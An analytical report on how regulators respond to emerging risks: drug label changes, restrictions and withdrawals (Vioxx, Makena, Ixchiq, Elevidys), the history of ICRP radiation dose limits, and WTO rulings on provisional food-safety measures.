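| Response | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Label change | New safety information that belongs in the label | Need for a new warning, a lower dose or a narrower approved use |
| Boxed warning | Serious risk, especially of death or serious injury | A box only in exceptional cases |
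| Restricted distribution | Benefits outweigh risks only with controls on prescribing, dispensing or use | Need for conditions that reduce the risk |
| Suspension | Drugs: an "imminent hazard" to public health. Vaccines and other biological products: grounds for revocation and a danger to health | Harm, lack of effect, or risks that outweigh benefits |
| Withdrawal | Evidence that the drug is unsafe, or no adequate proof that it works | The same as for suspension |

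Before 2007, the FDA had to negotiate a new warning with the manufacturer. If talks failed, it could threaten to withdraw the drug, but that threat was hardly credible in a dispute about wording. The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 let the agency order a label change. Once the FDA notifies a company of new safety information, the company has 30 days to propose wording or explain why the label needs no change. Discussions can take another 30 days. The FDA then has 15 days to issue an order, and the company has 15 days to submit the new label. That makes 90 days in all, unless the FDA extends the discussions or shortens the timetable to protect public health.

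The same act gave the FDA a general power to restrict distribution. American patients can get thalidomide, for example, only through a programme that controls who prescribes and dispenses it. The FDA must normally give notice and offer a hearing before it withdraws a drug against the company's wishes.

*Directive 2001/83/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001) sets out an urgent EU procedure. A member state or the European Commission must start it when safety data lead them to consider suspending a drug, revoking its licence or banning its supply. According to the European Medicines Agency's *Questions and answers*, a company cannot start the procedure itself, but it triggers one if it tells regulators that it has stopped selling a drug for safety reasons. Companies, doctors and the public have at most 20 days to send in data. The agency's safety committee makes a recommendation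 within 60 days of the start, and a second committee responds within another 30.

A member state that cannot wait may immediately suspend the drug on its own territory, but it must give the other member states its reasons by the next working day. The review then assesses the suspension within about three months. If the concern involves only drugs with an EU-wide licence, regulators use a separate procedure.

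### Rofecoxib: a warning in 2000 and a withdrawal in 2004

The FDA approved the painkiller rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx, in May 1999. Merck hoped it would cause fewer ulcers and stomach bleeds than older painkillers, and tested this in the VIGOR trial. According to *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors*, 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis took either 50 mg of rofecoxib a day or the older drug naproxen, and serious stomach damage was about half as common on rofecoxib.

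In the trial, 45 people on rofecoxib had a heart attack, stroke or other serious event involving a blood clot, compared with 19 on naproxen. *Cardiovascular Risk of Nonsteroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs* gives a relative risk of 2.37 (confidence interval 1.39 to 4.06). Twenty people on rofecoxib had heart attacks, compared with 4 on naproxen. The article that reported the trial in November 2000 included only 17 of the 20 heart attacks on rofecoxib. In 2005, the editors of the New England Journal of Medicine complained that some of the article's authors had known about the other three. The authors replied that these had occurred after a cut-off date set in advance.

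VIGOR had no placebo group, so it could not show whether rofecoxib caused heart attacks or naproxen prevented them. *Reporting bias in medical research* recounts that the trial article credited naproxen with protecting the heart. Naproxen does hinder clotting, as aspirin does. But to explain the whole difference, it would have had to prevent 58 per cent of clotting events (1 − 1/2.37), whereas aspirin prevents about a quarter in people with vascular disease. At the lower end of the confidence interval, naproxen would have needed to prevent only 28 per cent. Naproxen's protection was therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference, but the trial did not rule it out.

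The explanation made no difference to a patient choosing between rofecoxib and naproxen, because the rofecoxib group had more heart attacks either way. Per 100 people treated for a year, the rofecoxib group had about 0.8 fewer severe stomach or bowel events and about one more serious clotting event than the naproxen group.

An FDA advisory panel discussed the results in February 2001. The agency wanted the label to list the heart risk under "Warnings," but Merck objected. In April 2002, 14 months later, they agreed to put it in the less prominent "Precautions" section. The new text advised caution in patients with heart disease and did not recommend the 50 mg dose for long-term use. Merck still sold about $2.5 billion worth of the drug in 2003.

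Merck was also running the APPROVe trial to see whether rofecoxib prevented growths in the bowel. Its 2,586 participants took a placebo or 25 mg of rofecoxib, half the VIGOR dose. *A review of the benefits and risks of nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs* reports 46 clotting events on rofecoxib and 26 on placebo. The rates were 1.5 and 0.78 per 100 patient-years, a relative risk of 1.92, or one extra event for about every 140 people who took the drug for a year. Because the comparison was with a placebo, naproxen protecting the heart could not explain the difference. Merck withdrew rofecoxib worldwide on 30 September 2004.

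Estimates of the total harm from rofecoxib vary widely. An early FDA estimate was about 28,000 heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the United States between 1999 and 2003. Graham and colleagues (The Lancet, 2005) estimated 88,000 to 140,000 excess cases of serious heart disease, many of them fatal. They applied relative risks from the trials to the background rate of heart disease and the amount of rofecoxib that Americans took. Their result depends on whether ordinary patients, many of whom used the drug briefly, faced the same relative risk as people in the trials.

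### When each response was justified

A prominent warning was justified as soon as Merck and the FDA had the VIGOR results in 2000. FDA rules called for a warning once there was reasonable evidence of an association with a serious hazard, without proof of cause. VIGOR, a large randomised trial with more than twice as many clotting events in one group, met that test almost two years before the label changed.

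By the panel meeting of February 2001, there was also a good case for restrictions. People with heart disease faced the greatest potential harm, and they could take an older painkiller with a drug to protect the stomach. The FDA could have pressed Merck to exclude them from treatment and limit the dose while a placebo-controlled trial measured the risk. But until 2007 the FDA had no power to require a new trial of a drug it had already fully approved.

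The date for withdrawal is more debatable. Jüni and colleagues (2004), also in The Lancet, pooled the available trials and found that by the end of 2000 people on rofecoxib had had 2.3 times as many heart attacks as the comparison groups. From other studies, they estimated that naproxen prevented about 14 per cent of heart attacks, far too few to explain VIGOR's result. They concluded that Merck should have withdrawn the drug several years earlier. However, VIGOR supplied many of the heart attacks in their analysis, so the pooled result did not independently confirm VIGOR's.

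Experts still disagreed about rofecoxib after the APPROVe results. In February 2005 an FDA panel voted 17 to 15 that the drug could return to the market with restrictions, but Merck never brought it back. The New York Times reported that 10 of the 32 voters had ties to makers of such painkillers, and that the others had voted 14 to 8 against its return.

### Makena: approval with a duty to gather evidence

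Accelerated approval of a drug is similar to an interim limit. The FDA can approve a drug for a serious condition based on an early measure, such as a change in a protein, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a trial to confirm the benefit.

The FDA approved Makena in February 2011 to prevent premature birth in women who had already had one. In a trial of 463 women, the share giving birth before 37 weeks fell from 55 to 36 per cent, and the agency took that as a sign that babies would be healthier. In the confirmatory trial of about 1,700 women, reported in 2019, 11.0 per cent of those on Makena and 11.5 per cent of those on placebo gave birth before 35 weeks, and the babies in the Makena group were no healthier.

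FDA staff proposed withdrawal in 2020, but the manufacturer, Covis, did not agree, so the agency had to hold a hearing. According to BioPharma Dive, the dispute was partly about whether the drug might still help particular groups of women. Outside advisers voted 14 to 1 for withdrawal in October 2022. One of them, an obstetrician quoted by NPR (2023), supported another trial but questioned continued sales, asking, "is false hope really any hope at all?" The FDA ended the approval on 6 April 2023, effective that day. Fortune (2023) reported that the agency had never before forced a drug approved on promising early data off the market, because other companies had withdrawn theirs voluntarily.

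Women could therefore receive Makena, whose possible side effects include blood clots and depression, for about four years after the confirmatory trial failed. In December 2022, Congress changed the law to shorten such delays. The FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval. It must set the trial's conditions by the time of approval, and companies must report progress about every six months. If the trial fails or a company does not run it diligently, the FDA can use a faster withdrawal procedure, in which the company gets notice, an explanation, a meeting and a written appeal instead of the formal hearing that Covis had.

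The new law still leaves the decision to the FDA. Two drugs for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited muscle-wasting disease, failed to improve movement significantly in a confirmatory trial in November 2025. Their maker, Sarepta Therapeutics, responded by applying for full approval, citing experience with patients outside the trial. BioSpace's *Sarepta secures early 2027 FDA decision for Duchenne drugs* gives the FDA's deadline as 28 February 2027.

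### Ixchiq: different decisions on the same vaccine

Ixchiq is a vaccine made from a live, weakened form of the virus that causes chikungunya, a mosquito-borne disease with fever and severe joint pain. The FDA gave it accelerated approval in November 2023. In early May 2025, the EU suspended its use in people over 65 after reports of serious illness in older people, while regulators reviewed it, according to Gesund.at's *IXCHIQ Zulassung wird überprüft* (2025). On 9 May, American agencies recommended pausing its use in people aged 60 and over.

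The EU lifted its restriction in July, reasoning that chikungunya itself is especially dangerous to older people (News.at, *Valneva*). The United States ended its pause on 6 August with a stricter label. The FDA then suspended the licence on 22 August, citing four reports of serious reactions resembling chikungunya (Pharmaceutical Executive, *Valneva Reveals FDA’s Decision to Suspend Ixchiq’s License in the U.S*, 2025).

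The FDA (2025) counted 21 hospitalisations and three deaths among the reports, and noted that no trial had yet confirmed the clinical benefit. It attributed one death from brain inflammation directly to the vaccine because a test found the vaccine strain of the virus in the patient's spinal fluid. This finding is much stronger evidence of cause than a heart attack in someone taking a painkiller, but it does not show how often the vaccine causes such harm.

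Valneva gave up its American licence in January 2026. epocrates' *Chikungunya vaccine to be withdrawn from U.S. market amid new safety concerns* (2026) reported that this followed another serious event, of undetermined cause, in a younger adult who had received three vaccines together. In October the UK licence ended too. The British regulator, the MHRA, concluded in *IXCHIQ Chikungunya vaccine* (2026) that the balance of benefit and risk was no longer favourable.

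Valneva (2026) disagreed, pointing out that the UK had found no new danger and that the EU and Canada had kept the vaccine licensed after similar reviews. It also cited a programme in Brazil that had vaccinated more than 61,000 people aged 18 to 59 without new safety concerns. The programme provides useful evidence about younger adults, but the most serious reports had mainly involved older people.

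The disagreement comes partly from who will use the vaccine. A traveller on a short trip is unlikely to catch chikungunya, so even a small risk of a severe reaction could outweigh the benefit, while someone living through an outbreak has much more to gain. The UK's review concerned travellers. News.at notes that the US government has been critical of vaccines, which may have influenced the American decision, but British regulators later reached a similar conclusion.

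### Elevidys: keeping a therapy for some patients

Elevidys is a one-time gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. In March and June 2025, regulators and Sarepta learned of two patients, both unable to walk, who had died of liver failure after treatment. In June, Sarepta stopped supplying the therapy for such patients in the United States. In July, the FDA asked Sarepta to stop all American shipments, and the company refused at first but then gave in. A week later, the agency recommended resuming treatment for patients who could walk, according to BioSpace's *Sarepta could be ‘potential turnaround story’ with catalysts lined up into 2027*.

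Sarepta had agreed to a boxed warning in July (Parent Project Muscular Dystrophy, *FDA Approves New Safety Warning and Revised Indication for ELEVIDYS*, 2025), but the FDA did not approve the new label until 14 November. Patients who could not walk were at less risk from this delay because shipments for them had already stopped. The new label also limited the therapy to patients who can walk and are at least four years old. The FDA (2025) ordered the company to monitor 200 patients for liver damage for at least a year after treatment.

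The restriction excludes patients who cannot walk, who make up half of those with the disease according to BioSpace's *Sarepta’s DMD Gene Therapy Staves Off Disease Three Years After Treatment*. The restriction was still in force in November 2026, when Sarepta Therapeutics (2026) blamed the label for lower sales.

Sarepta is now testing whether sirolimus, a drug that suppresses the immune system, can protect the livers of about 25 patients who cannot walk. The trial may show whether sirolimus reduces liver injury, which is fairly common, but it is too small to show that the drug prevents deaths. Even if none of the 25 had liver failure, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 11 per cent.

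### Whether warnings change prescribing

Graded responses let the FDA protect the patients at highest risk from Elevidys without withdrawing the drug for everyone else, although a warning protects patients only if doctors act on it.

In *Contraindicated Use of Cisapride*, Smalley and colleagues (2000) measured how prescribing changed after a stronger warning about cisapride, a heartburn drug that could cause fatal disturbances of the heart's rhythm. In June 1998, the FDA strengthened the boxed warning against giving the drug to people with certain illnesses or alongside certain other drugs, and the manufacturer wrote to doctors. The researchers compared prescriptions at three sites in the year before and the year after. The share of users who should not have been taking cisapride fell by about two percentage points at each site, from 26 to 24 per cent, from 30 to 28 per cent and from 60 to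 58 per cent.

Other warnings have had a large effect, including on people they were not meant for. In 2003 and 2004 the FDA warned that antidepressants might increase suicidal thoughts in young people. Lu and colleagues (2014) found in the BMJ that antidepressant use among American adolescents then fell by about 31 per cent relative to the earlier trend. Poisonings with psychiatric drugs, which they used as a measure of suicide attempts, rose by about 22 per cent, but completed suicides did not change. Critics doubted that poisonings were a reliable measure, so the fall in use is better established than the harm it may have caused.

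A mild response can also delay a stronger one, because the regulator appears to have dealt with the problem. Rofecoxib stayed on sale for more than two years after its label changed. A regulator can limit this delay by setting a date to check prescription records and deciding in advance what restriction to impose if prescribing has not changed. One year of cisapride records was enough to show that the warning had barely worked. The manufacturer stopped marketing the drug in the United States in July 2000, two years after the stronger warning. By then, the FDA had received reports of 80 deaths.

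## Making the permanent revision: radiation dose limits from 1934 to today

A permanent limit needs better evidence than an emergency order, because employers and regulators will base their plans on it for years. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), a group of experts that a congress of radiologists set up in 1928, has recommended radiation limits for workers since the 1930s. Governments decide whether to make these limits law.

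### From visible injuries to cancer

Early limits used the roentgen, which measures how strongly X-rays or gamma rays ionise air. Modern limits use the sievert, which measures the energy that body tissue absorbs, weighted for the harm that different kinds of radiation do. For whole-body exposure to X-rays, one roentgen is roughly 10 millisieverts (mSv). The rem, a unit from the 1950s, is exactly 10 mSv. The conversions below assume a working year of 50 five-day weeks.

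| Year | Worker limit as written | Worker limit, mSv a year | Public limit, mSv a year | What had changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1934 | 0.2 roentgen per working day | about 500 | none | Doctors wanted to prevent visible injuries |
| 1950 | 0.3 roentgen per week | about 150 | none | Concern had spread to workers' children |
| 1958 | 5 rem a year on average | 50 | 5 | Concern about inherited damage and cancer had grown |
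| 1977 | 50 mSv a year | 50 | 5 | ICRP estimated the cancer risk but kept the limit |
| 1990 | 100 mSv over five years, at most 50 in one | 20 on average | 1 | The risk estimate rose, and ICRP adopted a new test of acceptable risk |
| 2007 | The same | 20 on average | 1 | The risk estimate had barely changed |

The 1934 limit was called a tolerance dose. Smith writes in *The International Commission on Radiological Protection* that experts of the 1930s believed a healthy person could tolerate 0.2 roentgen a day without skin damage, anaemia or reduced fertility. By the early 1950s, ICRP's list of harms also included malignant disease in the children of exposed workers. In 1956, geneticists warned that even small doses might cause mutations that people pass on to their children, and ICRP cut the limit again two years later.

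The 1958 limit was an average over a career. A worker's total dose could not exceed 5 rem for each year of age above 18, but he could receive up to 3 rem in any 13 weeks. He could therefore receive about 12 rem (120 mSv) in one year if he had received less in others. In 1966 ICRP adopted a yearly limit of 5 rem with the aim of keeping the risk of cancer and genetic damage "acceptable", although it did not yet have a figure for that risk.

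In 1977, ICRP published its first estimate of the risk of fatal cancer from radiation, about one death for every 100 people who each received one sievert. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Evolution of ICRP Recommendations 1977, 1990 and 2007* (2011) describes how ICRP used this figure to defend the existing limit. ICRP regarded an occupation as safe if accidents killed no more than 1 in 10,000 workers a year. Radiation workers under the 50 mSv annual limit typically received about 5 mSv, which implied a yearly risk of 1 in 20,000. But someone who received the full 50 mSv faced a risk of 1 in 2,000, five times the benchmark. ICRP compared the average radiation worker with the average worker elsewhere and did not consider those with the highest doses.

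### Linear risk and the duty to go below the limit

ICRP's estimates rely on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that cancer risk is proportional to dose, however small the dose. At a risk of 5 per cent per sievert, 100 mSv adds 0.5 percentage points to a person's lifetime risk of fatal cancer, and 1 mSv adds 0.005 percentage points.

Researchers cannot easily check the model's predictions at low doses. If 100,000 people each receive 10 mSv, the model predicts 50 extra deaths from cancer, but about 25,000 of these people would die of cancer anyway, and chance alone would commonly move that number by more than 100 in either direction. ICRP's *1990 Recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection* (1991) acknowledges that there is little direct evidence of harm at or below its limits. The commission extrapolated from higher doses, using estimates it thought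 unlikely to understate the harm.

Critics of the model argue that cells can repair the damage from small doses, so the risk may be lower than it predicts, or even zero. More recent evidence from workers gives the model some support. Richardson and colleagues (2023) reported in the BMJ on about 310,000 nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States, most of whom had received low doses over many years. Deaths from solid cancers rose by about 52 per cent per gray. A gray measures absorbed energy, and for X-rays and gamma rays it equals one sievert. The study cannot show that risk stays proportional to dose all the way down to zero, but it makes a high threshold hard to defend.

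If there is no safe dose, a limit can only mark the highest risk society will accept. People below the limit still face some risk, so ICRP also asks employers to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", taking economic and social factors into account. This principle, known as ALARA, became mandatory for American nuclear licensees in the 1990s, although a US proposal of July 2026 would drop it.

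In 1977 ICRP recommended cost-benefit analysis to decide what was reasonable. An employer should keep reducing doses until the next reduction would cost more than the harm it prevented. For example, a $100,000 shield might spare 20 workers 1 mSv a year for 25 years, or 0.5 sieverts in total. At a risk of 1 per cent per sievert, it would prevent 0.005 deaths, at $20 million per death prevented. If the risk is really 4 per cent per sievert, the cost falls to $5 million per death prevented, and the employer may have to buy a shield it could previously refuse.

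A higher risk estimate can therefore improve protection even before anyone changes the limit, provided employers redo their calculations. But ICRP never set a monetary value on avoiding a sievert of dose. By 1990 it had accepted that such decisions also involve preferences that a formula cannot settle, for instance between different kinds of harm. An inspector can enforce a dose limit much more easily than an employer's duty to do what is reasonable.

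### Why the cancer estimate rose in the 1980s

Most knowledge of radiation risk comes from the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. By the late 1980s, researchers had recorded more solid tumours among them, because these take longer to appear than leukaemia. The extra cases changed how ICRP predicted future cancers.

In 1977, ICRP had assumed an additive model, in which a given dose added a fixed number of cancers regardless of how common cancer was at the person's age. The later data fitted a multiplicative model better, in which radiation raises the natural cancer rate by a percentage. Suppose cancer normally kills 50 in 100,000 people a year at age 45 and 1,000 at age 75, and a dose causes 10 extra deaths at 45. The additive model also predicts 10 extra deaths at 75. The multiplicative model predicts 200, because 10 extra deaths at 45 is a 20 per cent increase. Most survivors who had been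 young in 1945 had not yet reached old age, so the choice of model greatly affected the estimated lifetime risk.

Scientists had also revised the survivors' doses. Nobody had worn a dosimeter, so they reconstructed each dose from the person's position, the shielding of buildings and the physics of the bombs. The 1986 reconstruction, DS86, greatly reduced the estimated dose from neutrons in Hiroshima. Gamma rays must therefore have caused some of the harm that researchers had attributed to neutrons, which made gamma rays look more dangerous. According to the Nuclear Energy Agency's history, however, the change of model was the main reason for the higher risk estimate.

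The survivors received their doses almost instantly, while workers usually receive theirs in small amounts over decades. ICRP assumed that radiation was half as harmful per sievert when people received it slowly or in low doses. It then put the risk of fatal cancer at 5 per cent per sievert for the whole population and 4 per cent for workers, who do not include children. With allowances for non-fatal cancers and inherited disorders, ICRP put the total for workers at 5.6 per cent. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Additional Background Materials* gives the 1977 estimate for fatal cancer as 1.25 per cent rather than 1 per cent, so the estimate for workers had risen three- or fourfold, depending on which 1977 figure is used.

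ICRP at first kept its limit when the evidence began to shift. In 1987 it acknowledged that the risk of fatal cancer might have doubled but argued that employers who followed ALARA would keep doses far below the limit. Smith, its scientific secretary, wrote in 1988 that the limits could await a full review "without any serious consequences". But Britain's National Radiological Protection Board had already advised employers in November 1987 to keep workers' average doses below 15 mSv a year.

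Two American associations of nuclear medicine specialists thought even the 1990 revision was premature. They argued that year that the evidence for a higher risk was shaky and that ICRP should wait for better data. Their members had expert knowledge of the subject, but they also used radiation to diagnose and treat patients, so they had reason to worry about the cost of tighter limits.

### How ICRP arrived at 20 mSv a year

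ICRP compared the lifetime risks of workers who received 10, 20, 30 or 50 mSv every year from age 18 to 65. Multiplying the total dose over 47 years by the risk per sievert gives approximate figures:

| Yearly dose | Total dose | Lifetime risk of fatal cancer at 1 per cent per sievert | At 4 per cent per sievert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mSv | 0.47 Sv | 0.5% | 1.9% |
| 20 mSv | 0.94 Sv | 0.9% | 3.8% |
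| 30 mSv | 1.41 Sv | 1.4% | 5.6% |
| 50 mSv | 2.35 Sv | 2.4% | 9.4% |

ICRP's more detailed calculation also gave a risk of nearly 4 per cent at 20 mSv, or 5 per cent after allowing for non-fatal cancers and inherited disorders. For comparison, almost a quarter of people die of cancer without any exposure at work.

The commission also concluded that a yearly risk of death of 1 in 1,000 was about the most that workers ordinarily accept, provided that they know of the risk, benefit from the work and already have all reasonable protection. Dividing this risk by 4 per cent per sievert gives a limit of 25 mSv a year. Using the 5.6 per cent figure for total harm instead gives about 18 mSv.

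That division ignores when the deaths occur. Most radiation-induced cancers appear late in life, so the yearly risk to someone who receives 20 mSv a year is low at first and passes 1 in 1,000 when they are in their early sixties. At 50 mSv a year, it passes that level in their mid-fifties. ICRP had to judge whether a death at 75 should count as much as one at 45, and whether to look at the peak risk, the yearly average or the lifetime total. A risk of 1 in 1,000 in each of 47 working years adds up to 4.7 per cent, close to the 5 per cent ICRP had calculated for 20 mSv a year.

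The new limit of 20 mSv was much lower than the old limit of 50 mSv, yet it allowed a higher estimated risk than ICRP had thought it was allowing in 1977. At the old estimate of 1 per cent per sievert, 50 mSv carried a risk of 5 in 10,000. At the new estimate of 4 per cent, 20 mSv carries a risk of 8 in 10,000. To keep the risk at 5 in 10,000, ICRP would have had to cut the limit to 12.5 mSv. The change was therefore partly a new decision about how much risk to accept.

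The public limit was harder to set. ICRP thought that people commonly dismiss a yearly risk of one in a million but may object to an imposed risk approaching 1 in 10,000. It also considered how much natural radiation varies from place to place. It settled on 1 mSv a year, which implies an average yearly risk of about 3 in 100,000. After Fukushima, Japan based its permanent food limits on the same dose.

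### The five-year average

At its June meeting, ICRP (1990) recorded a proposed worker limit of 20 mSv a year, with some flexibility between years. The drafting group wanted a fixed limit of 20 mSv in any year, and the twelve members split six to six. The chairman, Dan Beninson, favoured the stricter version but would not use his casting vote. The members compromised on 100 mSv over five years, with no more than 50 mSv in any one year. Roger Clarke, then a member and later chairman, gives this account in the Nuclear Energy Agency's history and knew of no other vote in the main commission.

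Under the compromise, a specialist who receives 50 mSv during a difficult repair can keep working with radiation, as long as their doses over the other four years total no more than 50 mSv. Under the linear model, 100 mSv carries the same risk whether the worker receives it evenly over five years or in only two of them, so averaging does not raise the highest lifetime risk that the limit permits.

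Averaging the limit over five years may raise the doses that people receive. A worker who receives 50 mSv in one year and 5 mSv in each of the next four averages 14 mSv a year and complies with the rule. If the limit applied to each year separately, the employer would have had to share the work among several people or find a way to do it with less exposure. Sharing the work lowers each person's risk but doesn't necessarily reduce the total dose, whereas better shielding reduces both. Averaging also requires records that follow workers from one employer to the next.

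### The lens of the eye

*International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP)* (2013), from Japan's Ministry of the Environment, shows that ICRP kept its whole-body limits in 2007. In 2011, ICRP made a much larger cut to the limit for the lens of the eye, where radiation can cause cataracts. For this kind of harm, ICRP does assume a threshold, which it defines as the dose that causes the effect in 1 per cent of people.

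The old thresholds for cataracts that impair vision were 5 gray for a single exposure and more than 8 gray for many small ones. Earlier studies had often ended too soon, because cataracts take longer to develop after lower doses. Longer studies of atomic-bomb survivors and Chernobyl clean-up workers then found clouding of the lens at much lower doses. In April 2011, ICRP lowered the threshold to 0.5 gray, regardless of how quickly a person receives the dose. It also cut the yearly limit from 150 mSv to 20 mSv, again averaged over five years, with a maximum of 50 mSv in any single year.

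A worker receiving the maximum dose each year would reach the new threshold in a little over three years under the old limit and in 25 years under the new one. Someone who received 20 mSv every year of a 47-year career would therefore still end well above the threshold. The new limit protects workers mainly because few of them receive the maximum every year.

The International Radiation Protection Association (IRPA, 2013) reported that practitioners were concerned about how to implement the change. Some specialists doubted that slight clouding of the lens would eventually impair sight, and pointed out that surgeons can usually treat cataracts. The procedure was also open to criticism, because ICRP (2011) released its statement before addressing the consultation comments on the report containing the evidence. Regulators learned of the danger sooner as a result, but critics could reasonably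 ask how much influence their comments would have.

The change mattered most to doctors and nurses who work beside the patient during X-ray-guided procedures. ARPANSA, the Australian radiation protection agency, warns in *Basis of health concern* that staff with a typical workload could greatly exceed the new limit without eye protection. With protective eyewear and well-adjusted equipment, they would probably receive only a few millisieverts a year, so the new limit looks achievable at modest cost.

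Governments still took years to act. In Japan, an advisory council recommended the change in 2018 and the government amended its rules in 2021, according to the Ministry of the Environment. An American advisory body, the National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements, recommended a lens limit of 50 milligray a year in 2016, which is less strict than ICRP's.

### Why the United States kept 50 mSv

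Most countries adopted the 1990 worker limit or planned to, but the United States kept 50 mSv a year. In May 1991, the NRC published a major revision of its rules based on ICRP's 1977 recommendations, which ICRP had already replaced. The revision did include the new public limit of 1 mSv, and it removed a provision that had allowed some workers 30 mSv in a single quarter.

The NRC later gave several reasons for not starting again. It argued that following every new ICRP position would burden companies without a matching benefit. Its "backfit rule" also requires any new demand on existing power reactors to improve safety sufficiently. American agencies generally follow presidential guidance on radiation, and that guidance dated from 1987 and did not reflect the new recommendations. In 2012 the NRC's commissioners again decided against 20 mSv, and in 2016 the agency stopped work on a wider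 update of its radiation rules.

The benefit of a lower limit depends on how many workers receive more than 20 mSv. In 1977, ICRP described workers' doses as log-normally distributed, with many low values, a few high ones and a mean of about 5 mSv. With that distribution, if 1 worker in 400 had received more than 50 mSv, about 3 in 100 would have received more than 20 mSv. Doses have fallen since then, and by the late 2010s American power-reactor workers with a measurable dose averaged roughly 1 mSv a year. A lower limit would therefore prevent few cancers but also require few changes to working practices. Most of the cost would come from rewriting rules, keeping five-year records and finding other ways to do the jobs with the highest doses.

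In May 2009, the American delegation to a Nuclear Energy Agency committee asked what adopting the 1990 recommendations had cost other countries. The committee chose to ask which areas of regulation had changed and what resources that had taken, rather than focus on monetary costs. It commissioned the history from Clarke and Wendy Bines, a former British regulator. The British rules they compare include those on pregnant workers, exemptions and the classification of workplaces, so adopting the recommendations involved much more than changing one number. But the Americans could not judge from a list of changed rules whether the benefits had outweighed the costs.

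### What the expert commission gained and lost

ICRP gives governments a common scientific basis for their limits, so they do not all have to reassess the survivor data themselves. It also explains its judgements and accepts that others may reach different conclusions. Its recommendations do not need every government's consent, so the United States could refuse the new worker limit but could not stop the European Union from adopting it. The disadvantage is that workers' legal protection varies by country.

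This arrangement is slow because ICRP and then each government must act. After ICRP's 1977 recommendations, the EU issued a directive in 1980 and Britain issued new regulations in 1985. After the 1990 recommendations, the directive came in 1996 and the British regulations in 1999, twelve years after ICRP acknowledged that the risk might have doubled. Part of the delay was deliberate. Smith explained that ICRP issued basic recommendations only every 10 to 15 years because it wanted a stable system as well as current science. In its 1990 recommendations, ICRP did promise to respond rapidly if new data made urgent change necessary.

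A stable dose limit suits a hazard that causes harm over decades and that employers can reduce before the limit changes. But workers whose employers relied on the legal limit, rather than on keeping doses as low as reasonably achievable (ALARA), had less protection until the limit changed.

The 1990 commission was also too narrow a group to represent everyone affected by its decisions on how much risk workers should accept. Three of its 13 members were based in the United States, two in Britain and none in Africa. They sat as experts, and trade unions and patients had no seats. The chairman worked at Argentina's atomic energy commission and the vice-chairman at a French nuclear research centre. ICRP relies on voluntary contributions, including regular support from organisations with an interest in radiological protection.

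These connections do not show that the limit was too high, and radiation experts are hard to find outside institutions that use radiation. ICRP also circulated a draft in 1989 and, after heavy criticism, abandoned its proposed framework for classifying exposures. But outsiders could only comment on the draft, while the members decided that a 1 in 1,000 yearly risk of death was tolerable for other people at work.

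## Testing a precautionary ban: Article 5.7 of the WTO food safety agreement

Countries can set different dose limits for their own workers without affecting each other much, but a limit on imported food also affects producers abroad. An importing country may ban foreign apples because they could carry a disease, or because its own growers want less competition. Either way, the exporter loses the market, and the importing government will give safety as its reason.

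The World Trade Organization (WTO) treaty for telling the two apart is the Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures (SPS Agreement), in force since 1995. Sanitary measures protect people and animals, and phytosanitary measures protect plants. A member that objects to another member's measure can take the dispute to a panel. Until 2019, the loser could appeal to a standing tribunal, the Appellate Body.

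### The bargain and its exception

Under the SPS Agreement, each country largely decides for itself how much risk to accept, but it must base its measures on a risk assessment and may not maintain them without sufficient scientific evidence. A government therefore has to defend its estimate of harm before the WTO. It may set stricter limits than international standards do if it has the science to support them. It may also rely on a minority scientific view, as long as the scientists who hold it are qualified and respected.

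Nobody can properly assess a hazard that scientists have barely studied. Prévost (2005), in *What Role for the Precautionary Principle in WTO Law after Japan-Apples?*, gives the example of harbour officials who discover insect pests as a shipment of produce arrives. They quarantine the shipment at once and test it afterwards. The treaty's negotiators wanted to permit this kind of action, and Article 5.7 lets a government adopt a provisional measure on four conditions:

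1. The relevant scientific evidence is insufficient.
2. The government bases the measure on the pertinent information that is available.
3. It seeks the additional information needed for a more objective assessment of the risk.
4. It reviews the measure within a reasonable period of time.

The first two conditions apply when a government adopts the measure, and the other two apply for as long as the measure stays in force. A measure that fails any one of them loses the protection of Article 5.7. The article sets no expiry date, so a provisional measure can lawfully last for years if the research is difficult.

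### Japan's fruit varieties: the duty to find out more

The first ruling on Article 5.7, in 1999, depended on the third and fourth conditions. Japan banned apples, cherries, walnuts and several other products that might carry the codling moth, a fruit pest. An exporting country could get the ban lifted by showing that a treatment, typically fumigation and cold storage, killed the moth. But it had to repeat the tests for every variety, so showing that a treatment worked on one kind of apple did not allow it to export another. The United States argued that no evidence showed that variety affected how well a treatment worked.

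Japan argued that its testing rule was at least a valid provisional measure. The Appellate Body disagreed, because Japan had not sought information on whether treatments worked differently on different varieties, and collecting general data was not enough. Japan had also failed to review the rule in time. The United States pointed out that the measure was 48 years old, but the Appellate Body counted only the four years since the SPS Agreement took effect. It found that even four years was too long, since the information would have been fairly easy to obtain.

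### Apples and modified crops: when evidence is insufficient

In 2003 Japan lost another case, this time over the first condition. Japan was trying to keep out fire blight, a bacterial disease that withers and darkens plants. It accepted American apples only from disease-free orchards with 500-metre buffer zones and at least three inspections a year. The United States argued that ripe apples without symptoms did not spread the disease.

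Japan replied that Article 5.7 should also cover "unresolved uncertainty", meaning doubts that remain after scientists have studied a hazard at length. The Appellate Body held that the article applies when evidence is insufficient, not whenever it is uncertain. Evidence is insufficient if it does not allow an adequate risk assessment. For example, a doctor cannot be certain whether a smoker will develop lung cancer, but can estimate the risk from decades of studies. For a newly invented chemical, there may be no evidence on which to base an estimate. Fire blight was like smoking, because scientists and growers had accumulated 200 years of studies and experience.

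A large body of research can still be insufficient if it has produced no reliable results. But a government cannot call its measure provisional just because the existing research fails to support it.

The panel on modified crops applied the same condition in 2006. The United States, Canada and Argentina had challenged delays in the European Union's approval of genetically modified crops, as well as bans by six member states on maize and oilseed rape that the EU had already approved. The panel found that the EU had unduly delayed approvals. It also ruled against the national bans, because EU scientific committees had assessed the crops and found them safe, which indicated that there was enough evidence to assess them.

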